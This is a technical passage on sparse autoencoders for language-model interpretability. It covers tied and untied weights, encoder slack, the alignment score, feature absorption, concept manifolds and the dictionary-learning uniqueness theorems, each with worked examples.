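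Tied weights require Z⁻¹ = Zᵀ, so Z must be orthogonal, which means its two rows are perpendicular unit vectors. Since neither row has negative entries, they can be perpendicular only if they have no non-zero position in common. Each row therefore has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, so Z can only be the identity or the swap of the two latents. In the linear case, tying still allowed a continuous range of rotations, but here the quadrant's edges rule those out.

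A sparsity requirement can also rule out the mixed solutions. Suppose each coordinate is a feature, some inputs contain only one feature, and we allow only one active latent on those inputs. The code of (1, 0) is the first column of Z and the code of (0, 1) is the second, so each column must have exactly one non-zero entry. The shear violates this because it gives (0, 1) the code (1, 1). The latents can then only be reordered and rescaled, even with untied weights.

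An L1 penalty leads to the same choice if the atoms have length one. After rescaling, the sheared solution has the atoms (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), and its penalty on an input (x₁, x₂) is λ(x₁ + 2.41x₂), compared with λ(x₁ + x₂) for the unmixed solution. No other pair of enclosing atoms has a lower penalty than the axes. A unit vector's coordinates add up to more than 1 only if it points strictly inside the quadrant, where an enclosing atom cannot lie. Each atom's coordinates therefore add up to at most 1, so the activations must add up to at least x₁ + x₂.

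This result depends on the inputs with only one feature. If both coordinates always lay between 1 and 2, the data would occupy a narrower wedge, bounded by the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Atoms along these directions would still reconstruct every input exactly, and their L1 penalty would be about a quarter lower than that of atoms along the axes. Minimising the penalty would then produce atoms that mix the features, because it moves the atoms towards the edges of the data, and those edges coincide with the features only if each feature sometimes occurs alone.

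Tying is less helpful when the features overlap. Let the features be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and let the data be all their non-negative combinations. A tied SAE with two latents can reconstruct these data exactly only if its atoms are perpendicular, so it cannot use both d₁ and d₂ as atoms. The solution is also no longer unique, because the data span an angle of 53 degrees and a perpendicular pair of atoms can rotate through 37 degrees while still enclosing them.

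An untied SAE can use the true features as atoms, with the rows of D⁻¹, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), as its encoder. If the features have strengths s₁ and s₂, its L1 penalty is λ(s₁ + s₂), lower than the λ(s₁ + 1.4s₂) for a tied SAE whose atoms lie along the axes. For these data, untying the weights makes the correct dictionary available, and the penalty favours it.

### Slack in the encoder rows

An example with the same two atoms shows how much the encoder can vary while the dictionary and the codes stay correct. Only one atom occurs at a time, so every activation is sd₁ or sd₂ for some positive strength s, and the correct codes are (s, 0) and (0, s).

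Latent 1 must respond to sd₁ with exactly s, so its row satisfies e₁ · d₁ = 1, which means that e₁ = (1, a) for some number a. It must also stay silent on d₂. With ReLU and no bias, this requires

e₁ · d₂ = 0.6 + 0.8a ≤ 0

or a ≤ −0.75. Every such value gives the same codes, the same reconstructions and the same sparsity penalty on all the data. Latent 2 has a similar range of rows, (p, 1.25 − 0.75p) with p ≤ 0.

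The cosine similarity between e₁ and its atom d₁ is 1/√(1 + a²). It is 0.8 at a = −0.75 and 0.45 at a = −2, and it approaches zero as a becomes more negative. The latent fires on the same inputs with the row (1, −2) as with the row (1, −0.75), and no input in the data has a negative second coordinate. But (1, −2) points mostly along the negative second axis, so someone who read it as the direction the latent detects might wrongly conclude that the latent responds mainly to a negative second coordinate.

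Tied weights would set e₁ = (1, 0), so latent 1 would wrongly fire on d₂. The code for d₂ would be (0.6, 1) and the reconstruction (1.2, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. A bias of −0.6 on each latent would silence latent 1, but it would also cut latent 2 from 1 to 0.4, so the error would still be 0.36. The best shared bias, −0.3, would reduce the error to 0.072, but both latents would still fire.

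TopK with k = 1 allows a wider range of values for a, because latent 1's pre-activation on d₂ only has to be below latent 2's, which is 1. Any a below 0.5 satisfies this, including the tied value a = 0. The cosine similarity between the row and the atom can therefore be anything from just above 0 up to 1 without changing the codes.

If the two atoms also occur together, exact reconstruction allows only one value of a. For x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂, latent 1 computes s₁ + s₂(e₁ · d₂), which equals s₁ for all strengths only if e₁ · d₂ = 0, so a must be −0.75. With a = −2, the input d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8) gives latent 1 a pre-activation of 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. The latent stays off although its feature is present, and the reconstruction is d₂ alone, with an error of 1. But if this happened on one input in a thousand, the average error would rise by only 0.001, so rare combinations of features constrain the encoder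 only weakly.

Noise also narrows the range. If each coordinate carries independent noise with variance τ², and latent 2 stays silent, the average error on inputs containing d₁ is (1 + a²)τ², which is lower for rows closer to the atom. This difference may again be small. With τ² = 0.001, the errors at a = −0.75 and a = −2 differ by about 0.003.

With more atoms, there may be no encoder in which each row responds only to its own atom. A row can do this only if its atom is not a non-negative combination of the others. In the three-atom example at the beginning, the third atom is such a combination, since (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6(1, 0) + 0.8(0, 1). Any row that responds to the third atom must therefore respond to at least one of the other two, which is why tilting the encoder only partly fixed that example.

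For atoms that occur in arbitrary combinations, exact codes would require ED = I, the K-by-K identity matrix. An overcomplete SAE cannot satisfy this because ED has rank at most N, which is less than K. Its encoder cannot cancel all interference between features, and the best compromise depends on which features occur together in the data. An encoder row therefore carries information about other features as well as its own.

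### Why researchers untied the weights

Early SAEs for language models included both tied and untied designs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tied the encoder and decoder weights in SAEs for two small Pythia models, while Bricken and colleagues, working in parallel at Anthropic, left them untied. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* lists this as one of the main differences between two otherwise similar architectures. Both had a single wide hidden layer, ReLU, and a loss that added a sparsity term to the reconstruction error. Unlike Anthropic's SAEs, the tied ones had a bias only in the encoder.

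Tying assumes that a feature is a single direction, so the same direction should both detect and represent it, which is true when features are perpendicular. When features overlap, as they must in superposition, the encoder row also has to cancel interference, which the atom does not have to do, so the two directions differ. Nanda made this argument, and the slack family is an example.

Bricken and colleagues described the encoder as a fast approximation to sparse coding, the problem of finding the sparsest code for an activation given a known dictionary. Standard sparse coding algorithms take many non-linear steps per input, whereas an SAE encoder has one matrix multiplication and one activation function. Having weights separate from the decoder's gives the encoder more capacity to approximate these algorithms.

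However, they worried that too powerful an encoder might recover features that the language model itself could not access, since the model's own layers have roughly the same structure as an SAE encoder. This concern supports using a simple encoder but gives no reason to tie its weights to the decoder's.

The gap between encoder rows and decoder atoms is limited evidence for untying, because it shows that training used the extra freedom but not that this improved detection. In the slack family, encoders whose rows have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with their atoms produce exactly the same codes as encoders at 0.8. Feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific latent has taken over its direction, also tilts encoder rows away from their atoms. A better argument for separate weights is that tying them makes reconstruction worse, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026)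 found in *Aligned Training* for SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

### Measured gaps between encoder rows and atoms

Liu and Deng measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and decoder atom in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The average was about 0.8 in most layers, but only about 0.55 in the early ones. In Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, the average was much lower than in Gemma Scope at every depth.

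In the two-atom example, the atoms have a similarity of 0.6, so the encoder row that cancels interference from the second atom has a similarity of 0.8 with the first. In general, if the atoms have similarity c, the row has similarity √(1 − c²) with the first atom. For a real SAE, we cannot work backwards from a row's tilt to the similarity between two atoms, because the row may cancel interference from many atoms at once and some of its tilt may not be needed to cancel any.

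Initialisation affects these measurements too. *Gemma Scope* used tied initialisation, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors began with a similarity of 1. Bricken and colleagues used a standard random initialisation, in which the two vectors start almost perpendicular, so any similarity in their final SAEs had to develop during training. Where the data don't fully determine the weights, two SAEs with the same codes can keep different gaps between their encoder and decoder vectors because they were initialised differently.

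The gap matters when researchers read meanings directly from the weights. Liu and Deng compared encoder rows with token embeddings, and atoms with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted a latent as semantic if the tokens closest to it formed a coherent group. In Gemma 2 9B, 25.2% of the latents counted as semantic using encoder rows and 25.6% using atoms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 8.9% and 20.8%. The encoder rows in Llama matched input tokens mainly in early layers, while the atoms matched output tokens mainly in late ones.

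An analyst who looked at only one side of each latent would therefore have reached different conclusions about which layers of Llama contain semantic features, depending on which side they chose. Llama's token vectors could also contribute to this difference, because Llama 3.1 8B has separate vectors for input and output, while Gemma 2 uses the same ones for both. Even an SAE with tied weights could give different answers in the two comparisons for Llama.

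### The alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung measure the relation between row and atom with the alignment score, the inner product

aᵢ = eᵢ · dᵢ

Rescaling a latent does not change its alignment score, since the factors s and 1/s cancel. Cosine similarity is also unchanged, but the alignment score additionally measures how strongly a latent responds to its own output. If we add zᵢdᵢ to an activation, the latent's pre-activation rises by aᵢzᵢ, so a score of 1 means that it rises by exactly zᵢ.

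To motivate 1 as the ideal score, Brzozowski and Chung consider an SAE with a single latent and no bias, applied to a single data point x. Perfect reconstruction requires x = αd, where α = e · x is the activation. Substituting the first equation into the second gives α = α(e · d), so e · d = 1.

Every solution in both worked families satisfies this condition. In the mixing family, ED = ZZ⁻¹ = I, so every latent scores 1 whether or not it mixes the features. In the slack family, e₁ · d₁ = 1 for every value of a. A score of 1 therefore doesn't rule out a wrong dictionary or any amount of slack in the encoder, and a method that fixes every score at 1, such as their aligned training, doesn't eliminate any solution in either family.

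A low score is more informative. Most of the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained contained a cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely, on around one token in ten million in one SAE, and almost none of these were interpretable. Firing rates alone did not always separate this cluster from the ordinary latents, but combining them with biases and the same inner product did. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents belonged to such a cluster. The encoder rows of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, though their atoms did not, and 95% of these latents fired on one input.

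Brzozowski and Chung found that the distribution of alignment scores has peaks near 1 and near 0 in SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are artefacts of training. They tested the score by comparing it with two existing measures of quality.

The first measure was rediscovery, the highest cosine similarity between a latent and any latent in a second, larger SAE. For an SAE on one layer of a Pythia model, Brzozowski and Chung found a correlation of 0.65 between this measure and the alignment score, so a linear fit explains about 42% of the variance in rediscovery. The correlation is useful in practice because computing the alignment score does not require training a second SAE. However, much of the correlation could come from the contrast between the two peaks, in which case the score would help to filter out bad latents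 but not to rank good ones.

The second measure was automated interpretability, in which a language model judged how well a short description accounts for a latent's activations. Its correlation with the alignment score was only 0.32, so alignment explains about 10% of the variance in interpretability. So many latents whose encoder and decoder are well aligned are still hard to describe, and some poorly aligned ones have good descriptions.

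## Dictionaries that fit as well as the true one, or better

Tying the encoder to the decoder removes the slack in the encoder rows and much of the freedom to mix features, but it does not guarantee a unique dictionary. A tied SAE with spare latents can still reconstruct the data exactly from the wrong atoms, sometimes with a lower sparsity penalty than the right atoms would give.

### Four atoms in a plane

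Let N = 2 and K = 4. Choose any two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and use u, −u, v and −v as both the atoms and the encoder rows, with zero biases. If u · x is positive, the latent for u is active. If it is negative, the latent for −u is active instead. Either way, the pair contributes (u · x)u to the reconstruction. The pair for v works in the same way, so

x̂ = (u · x)u + (v · x)v = x

The reconstruction is exact for every point in the plane, with at most two active latents and tied weights. The direction of u does not matter, so we can rotate the four atoms together by any angle. ReLU would normally prevent this, but two latents with opposite atoms act together like one linear latent, so the same rotations are possible as in the tied linear autoencoder. If the true features lie along the horizontal and vertical axes, a rotation of 45 degrees turns every atom into an equal mixture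 of two features.

If some inputs contain only one feature, counting active latents can rule out the rotated solutions, however rare those inputs are. Such an input needs one active latent when the atoms lie along the axes and two otherwise.

The L1 penalty requires more single-feature inputs to favor the axes. Suppose two-feature inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and one-feature inputs have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the two-feature inputs, the activations add up to 1 on average for atoms along the axes, but only 0.94 for atoms along the diagonals. On the one-feature inputs, the averages are 0.5 for the axes and 0.71 for the diagonals. The axes therefore have a lower penalty only if more than about 22% of the inputs contain a single feature.

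*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a small network that stored four features in two dimensions, as two opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. Every input contained one feature from each pair, so no feature appeared alone. When the two features' strengths varied independently, the activations filled a square, and nearly all the SAEs learned atoms along its diagonals. A few runs learned atoms along the axes, but other runs reached a lower loss with atoms that mixed features.

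The experimenters considered this a failure. One reader replied that the plane has infinitely many perpendicular bases and that nothing in the SAE's training data indicated which one the experimenters had chosen. Another pointed out that diagonal atoms allow smaller activations. The experimenters conceded the point for a version of the data in which the two strengths were always equal, because every activation then lay on a diagonal and the diagonals were the sparser description.

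For a circular feature, no rotation of the dictionary is better than any other. If the activations lie on a circle of radius r, with every angle equally likely, then every rotation of the four atoms gives zero error, two active latents on almost every input, and latent activations that sum to 1.27r on average. More data would not help pick out one rotation, because the distribution is the same after any rotation.

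Extra atoms do not settle the matter either. With K evenly spaced atoms, each point on the circle lies between two neighbouring atoms, and a code that uses only those two reconstructs it exactly. The activations then add up to 1.05r on average for eight atoms and 1.01r for sixteen. The L1 penalty thus favours ever finer divisions of the circle, and at each level of fineness we can still rotate the whole set of atoms. (With more than four atoms, an SAE encoder can only approximate these codes, because each latent would need a different linear function on either side of its atom.)

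### Zero loss without the true features

Tang and colleagues give a general condition for perfect reconstruction. They assume that features are so sparse that inputs with two or more of them contribute almost nothing to the loss. What remains is

Σ_d M_d ‖w_d − Dσ(Ew_d)‖²

where w_d is the direction of feature d, and the weight M_d is the probability that the feature occurs alone multiplied by its mean squared strength. This sum is zero exactly when w_d = Dσ(Ew_d) for every feature.

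The condition requires the autoencoder to reconstruct each feature, but it does not require any atom to equal w_d or any feature to have its own latent. The four rotated atoms satisfy the condition for every possible feature in the plane.

The condition also gives fewer equations than there are weights. With n features in N dimensions, it gives nN equations, while an encoder and decoder with K latents have 2KN weights. Tang and colleagues describe the system as underdetermined when there are more latents than features. By this count, it is underdetermined even when the two numbers are equal, as in the earlier example of slack in the encoder rows, which had two features and two latents.

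The true dictionary can even fit worse than a wrong one. Tang and colleagues show that using the true features as tied weights generally leaves a small error, because latents for overlapping features also fire. In the earlier example with the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this error was 0.36 on the second feature. A tied SAE with the atoms ±u and ±v reconstructs both features exactly at any rotation. So without a sparsity penalty, a tied SAE with four latents has a lower loss with these wrong atoms than with the two true features and two dead latents.

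Trained SAEs can end up at such solutions. In an example with four known features, Tang and colleagues found that the loss was close to zero even though none of the learned encoder rows lined up with a true feature. The decoder atoms had rotated to match the encoder.

A larger benchmark in the same paper had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on 1% of inputs, so an input contained ten features on average. The SAEs had 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some encoder row pointed in nearly the same direction. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features, and a ReLU SAE recovered none.

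The ReLU result is weak evidence about sparse codes, because that SAE was not sparse. It had about 2,787 active latents per input, more than three times the number of input dimensions, compared with 54 for the TopK SAE. A JumpReLU SAE with about 1,572 active latents also recovered nothing. In a separate test of TopK, recovery was 86.7% with k = 128, 93.9% with k = 64 and 100% with k = 32. Limiting the number of active latents to 32 was thus enough to recover every feature on these data, despite the 15,000 spare latents.

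The benchmark may also undercount recovered features, because it scores encoder rows instead of atoms. In the slack family, the encoder row (1, −2) has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with its feature, so the benchmark would count that feature as missed even though the atoms and codes are exactly right. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to the underdetermined equations and propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions known in advance.

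### Stalled training is a different problem

In the earlier two-latent example of stalled training, one latent fires for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other is dead. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. Its loss is 1 and the true solution's is 0, so we can tell them apart by their loss, which we cannot do with the rotated atoms.

They state a theorem that such points are common. If some encoder can produce a given division of the features among the latents, and at least one latent responds to several features, then according to the theorem there is a partial minimum with that firing pattern and a positive loss. This is too broad as stated, because the two-latent example depends on the features having equal weight. If (1, 0) had twice the weight of (0, 1), alternating between the best encoder and the best decoder would turn latent 1 towards (1, 0), and latent 1 would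 not fire for both features at any partial minimum. Training could still stall, but at a point where one latent represents a single feature and the other feature is missing.

Resampling can help in these cases by restarting dead latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Tang and colleagues found that it lowered the final loss of an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Feature absorption

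In feature absorption, the sparsity penalty makes the loss lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024), when they found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". Absorption arises when one feature, the child, occurs only together with another, the parent.

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The possible inputs are p, for other words that start with S, and p + c, for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly:

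| | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder rows | p and c | p − c and c |
| Atoms | p and c | p and p + c |
| Code for p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent stays off for "short" because (p − c) · (p + c) = 0. The child's atom, p + c, already includes p, so one latent reconstructs "short" instead of two. If we rescale that atom to length one, its activation becomes √2, so the L1 norm of the code for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41.

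Between these two dictionaries lies a continuous family. For any t from 0 to 1, the encoder rows p − tc and c with the atoms p and tp + c also reconstruct both inputs exactly. With atoms of length one, the L1 norm of the code for "short" is

1 − t + √(1 + t²)

which falls steadily as t increases. Reconstruction error cannot distinguish between these solutions, and the penalty is lowest at full absorption. The alignment score does not distinguish them either, because both latents score exactly 1 for every t.

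Chanin and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an untied SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE learned the absorbing dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two features. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier write-up of these experiments, reports that on an input with both feature 0 and feature 1, a single latent fired at 1.42, close to the predicted √2.

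In further runs where the strength of the parent feature varied, absorption was only partial. On inputs that also contained the child, the parent latent fired at 0.20 when the parent's strength was 1.0, at 0.10 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The family above gives the same three values for t = 0.8. The child's atom adds p and c in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent supplies the rest of p when the parent is relatively strong.

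In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, both latents fired when both features were present. With a coefficient of 0.02, absorption was complete, and the SAE reconstructed the child alone as roughly half of p plus half of c. At the higher coefficient, absorption reduced the L1 penalty by more than it increased the reconstruction error on these rare inputs.

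Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a related collapse pays off. They consider k child features that are active together, such as kinds of fruit, and a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. A single latent for the shared parent direction is cheaper than one latent per child when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

where α measures how far each child differs from the parent. We can recover the formula by comparing costs: separate latents cost kλ, while the shared latent costs λ plus an error of kα². This collapse loses the differences between the children. In the "short" example, by contrast, absorption loses nothing, so any positive penalty on active latents favours it.

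### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language-model SAEs using words' first letters, where the right answer is known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the SAE's latents for that letter.

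In one SAE from *Gemma Scope*, the word "short" activated a latent specific to that word. This latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one. Switching off the word-specific latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe direction from its atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

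They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only words where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent has a dominant effect. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has moved the information about the first letter to another position in the text.

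Activations alone might not show that the absorbing dictionary is wrong. The inputs p and p + c could equally come from two mutually exclusive features whose directions happen to overlap, in which case the absorbing dictionary would be the true one. If the two strengths vary independently, exclusive features explain the data less simply, but if the strengths always rise and fall together, both explanations remain possible. The test on "short" provides further evidence. Removing the probe direction removed the effect, so the model uses the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other words, which is a reason to call the absorbing dictionary wrong.

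Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently, as one of the partial minima in which training can stall. They prove that when a latent responds to several related concepts, such as breeds of dog, an encoder exists that gives one breed its own latent and leaves the rest together. Their proof shows that this pattern is possible, but not that training favours it. Chanin and colleagues, however, prove that absorption lowers the loss. If they are right, better optimisation will produce more absorption, and repeated runs may agree on the same wrong dictionary. Absorption is also more common in sparser SAEs, which suggests that the sparsity penalty causes it.

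### How far tying prevents absorption

Absorption requires encoder rows that differ from their atoms. In the family above, the rows p − tc and c match the atoms p and tp + c only when t = 0, so tied weights exclude every absorbing member. In the experiments in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tied SAEs recovered the true features. They still did so with ten features in nine dimensions, where the features had to overlap, though with nonzero reconstruction error.

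This success depends partly on how often the child occurs. A tied SAE can also reconstruct p and p + c exactly with the perpendicular atoms (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2. The activations of these mixed atoms sum to 1.41 on both inputs, whereas those of the true atoms sum to 1 on p and 2 on p + c. If the child accompanies a fraction f of the parent's occurrences, the true atoms' sum averages 1 + f, so the L1 penalty favours the mixed atoms once f exceeds about 0.41. The toy experiments used f = 0.2, which is low enough for the penalty to favour the true atoms.

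*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the toy experiments, examines SAEs with more or fewer latents than there are features. With eight latents for four independent features, an untied SAE used a spare latent for a combination of two features, which again lowers the penalty when both are present. A tied SAE learned the four features, and its other latents died. With five latents for twenty features, however, tied SAEs failed too. When two features that had latents always occurred with a third that had none, the two latents absorbed part of the third feature and a negative part of each other.

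The experimenters also trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still saw absorption or something like it. This could be because the SAEs had too few latents, but nobody knows how many features the model has.

A commenter on the original post called untied weights "a weird hack" but said that SAEs on real problems are much less sparse without them. The post's author answered that sparsity gained through absorption is not a benefit, and that a model may have features, such as "noun", that are active on a large share of inputs. On this view, absorption could have caused the gap between encoder rows and atoms that persuaded earlier researchers to untie the weights. Full absorption gives each row a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its atom.

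Whether to tie the weights depends on the purpose of the SAE. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to measure how many features a network stores. It ties the weights so that each feature is a single direction, even though this may make reconstruction worse.

### Concepts that are curved surfaces

Some concepts may have no true list of directions for an autoencoder to miss, unlike those in the examples of absorption. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, which are curved surfaces with few dimensions. A single direction with a varying strength is the simplest case. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days of the week form a circle and years form a helix. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next,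 the model's predictions changed gradually too, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

An SAE can represent such a surface in two ways. It can use the same small group of atoms for every point, with those atoms spanning the space around the surface. Or it can tile the surface, with different atoms covering different regions, as the sixteen atoms did with the circle. Several tilings can represent the same surface equally well, so two training runs may produce different atoms without either being wrong.

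Bhalla and colleagues prove a result about capture for a surface in a k-dimensional space spanned by k dictionary atoms, where the inner product between any two atoms is below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the surface well, an idealised sparse code using those k atoms does too. For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is ⅓. The theorem applies to the plane rather than to a particular pair of atoms within it, because rotating the pair within the plane doesn't change its span.

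Real SAEs did not reach this ideal. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well small groups of atoms reconstructed each surface. Reconstruction kept improving as they added atoms, well beyond the number of dimensions the surface occupied. They call this dilution, meaning that many overlapping atoms share the surface but no compact group accounts for it. On the surface representing years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others responded to particular decades. On the surface representing days, the shape of the region each latent covered depended on the type of SAE.

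In tests with 48 artificial surfaces, the outcome depended on k, the number of active latents. With a small k, the SAE broke each surface into separate pieces. With an intermediate k, it captured each surface compactly, and with a large k, it diluted each surface across many latents. A researcher's choice of k can therefore determine whether a circle representing the days of the week appears as seven separate days, one plane or many overlapping latents.

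Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent tilings may help explain why SAEs learn different features in different runs. When they compared SAEs, individual atoms matched poorly, while the geometry on a given surface matched well. But those SAEs differed in architecture and sparsity, so the comparison does not show how much of the disagreement between otherwise identical runs comes from curved concepts.

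## When sparse data determine a unique dictionary

In the earlier examples, limiting the number of active latents ruled out some of the wrong dictionaries. Classical dictionary learning, which predates sparse autoencoders (SAEs), includes theorems about when such a limit leaves only one dictionary. Song and colleagues use these theorems to explain why SAEs differ between runs.

Suppose that every data vector is exactly x = Dz, where D has K atoms and z is k-sparse. There is no encoder, so z may be any k-sparse vector, including one with negative entries. The dictionary D is unique if every dictionary with K atoms that reconstructs the same data exactly from k-sparse codes has the same atoms as D, up to order, length and sign.

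### Spark, coherence and restricted isometry

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have spark 3, because no two of them are parallel but the third is a combination of the others. Adding the atom (−1, 0) would lower the spark to 2.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains why every k-sparse code is unique when the spark of the dictionary D is greater than 2k. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ have the same reconstruction, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, either the codes are equal or some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. A spark above 2k rules out the second case.

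The converse also holds. If some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, we can write the dependence as an equation with at most k atoms on each side, which gives one vector two different k-sparse codes. The spark condition, that no two different k-sparse codes have the same reconstruction, is therefore equivalent to a spark above 2k. The three atoms in the plane satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which is why (1.2, 1.6) had the two codes (0, 0, 2) and (1.2, 1.6, 0).

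The spark cannot exceed N + 1, because any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are dependent. Random Gaussian atoms reach this maximum with probability one, so their codes are unique for k up to N/2, however many atoms there are. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that finding the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is efficient in general.

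Mutual coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between two different atoms. In the example the similarities are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8. Bruckstein and colleagues give the bound

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

The matrix of inner products of p unit-length atoms has ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most μ elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ is below 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is invertible and the atoms are linearly independent.

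For the three atoms, the bound is 2.25. The spark is an integer, so it must be at least 3, which is its actual value. The bound is weak for large dictionaries. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so coherence can guarantee unique codes only up to k = 14, while the spark can be large enough to guarantee them up to k = 384.

A third measure shows how close two sparse codes come to having the same reconstruction. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the restricted isometry constant δₛ as the smallest number for which

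(1 − δₛ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖c‖²

for every s-sparse vector c. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no non-zero difference between two k-sparse codes has a reconstruction of zero, so the codes are unique. For atoms of length one, δ₂ equals the coherence, which is 0.8 in the example. There δ₃ = 1, because some combination of the three atoms is zero.

The constant also sets a minimum distance between the reconstructions of two different sparse codes, which matters when data are noisy. The codes (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 1.41 apart, but their reconstructions are only 0.63 apart, the smallest distance that δ₂ = 0.8 allows for codes that far apart.

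### Atoms that always occur together

Spark, coherence and restricted isometry are properties of the dictionary alone. If the spark is high enough, anyone who knows D can in principle find the one correct code for each input. Finding D itself also depends on which atoms the data combine. Bruckstein and colleagues treat these two claims separately, and for finding the dictionary they also require a "sufficiently diverse" set of examples.

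An example with k = 2 shows that the extra requirement is needed. Take five atoms in four dimensions: the four coordinate directions d₁ to d₄, and d₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). Any four of them are independent, so the spark is 5 and the spark condition holds. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ always occur together, with strengths a and b that vary independently, and that all other inputs combine two of d₃, d₄ and d₅. Now replace d₁ and d₂ with

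u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)  and  v = (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)

Since ad₁ + bd₂ = (0.6a + 0.8b)u + (0.6b − 0.8a)v, every input still has a 2-sparse code. The new dictionary also has spark 5. Each dictionary therefore gives every input exactly one 2-sparse code, and no amount of data from this source would let us tell them apart.

Requiring non-negative codes would not make the dictionary unique. We could keep d₁ and replace d₂ with d₂ − ½d₁, because ad₁ + bd₂ = (a + ½b)d₁ + b(d₂ − ½d₁), and the new codes a + ½b and b are non-negative whenever a and b are.

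The problem remains if d₁ sometimes occurs without d₂, but d₂ never occurs without d₁. For any number c,

ad₁ + bd₂ = (a − cb)d₁ + b(d₂ + cd₁)

so d₂ + cd₁ can take the place of d₂. Feature absorption arises in the same situation, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A limit of two active atoms leaves the child's direction undetermined even before a sparsity penalty favours a particular choice. Inputs that combined d₂ with d₃ would expose the replacement, because they would need three of the new atoms.

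The requirement on the combinations in the data is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues omit it in their exact-recovery theorem for ordered SAEs, where they infer from the spark condition that the dictionary is unique.

### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that enough variety in the data makes the dictionary unique. Let T be the number of possible supports, where a support is a choice of k of the K atoms. One set of kT² codes, with kT for each support, is enough for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. The data that such a dictionary produces from these codes uniquely determine both the dictionary and the codes. This holds even when rival dictionaries are allowed to violate the spark condition.

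For k = 1, one sample per atom is enough. Let sample i be the atom dᵢ itself. If a rival reconstructs every sample from a 1-sparse code, each sample is a multiple of a single rival atom:

dᵢ = cᵢ d′_π(i)

Here π(i) is the index of the rival atom that reconstructs sample i. The number cᵢ cannot be zero, because dᵢ would then be zero, and the code with a 1 in position i would have the same reconstruction as the all-zero code.

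Two samples cannot use the same rival atom either. If π(i) = π(j), then dᵢ/cᵢ = dⱼ/cⱼ, so two different 1-sparse codes would have the same reconstruction under D, which the spark condition rules out. The K samples therefore use all K rival atoms, so D′ consists of the atoms of D, reordered and rescaled. By the spark condition, the codes also agree, up to the corresponding reordering and rescaling.

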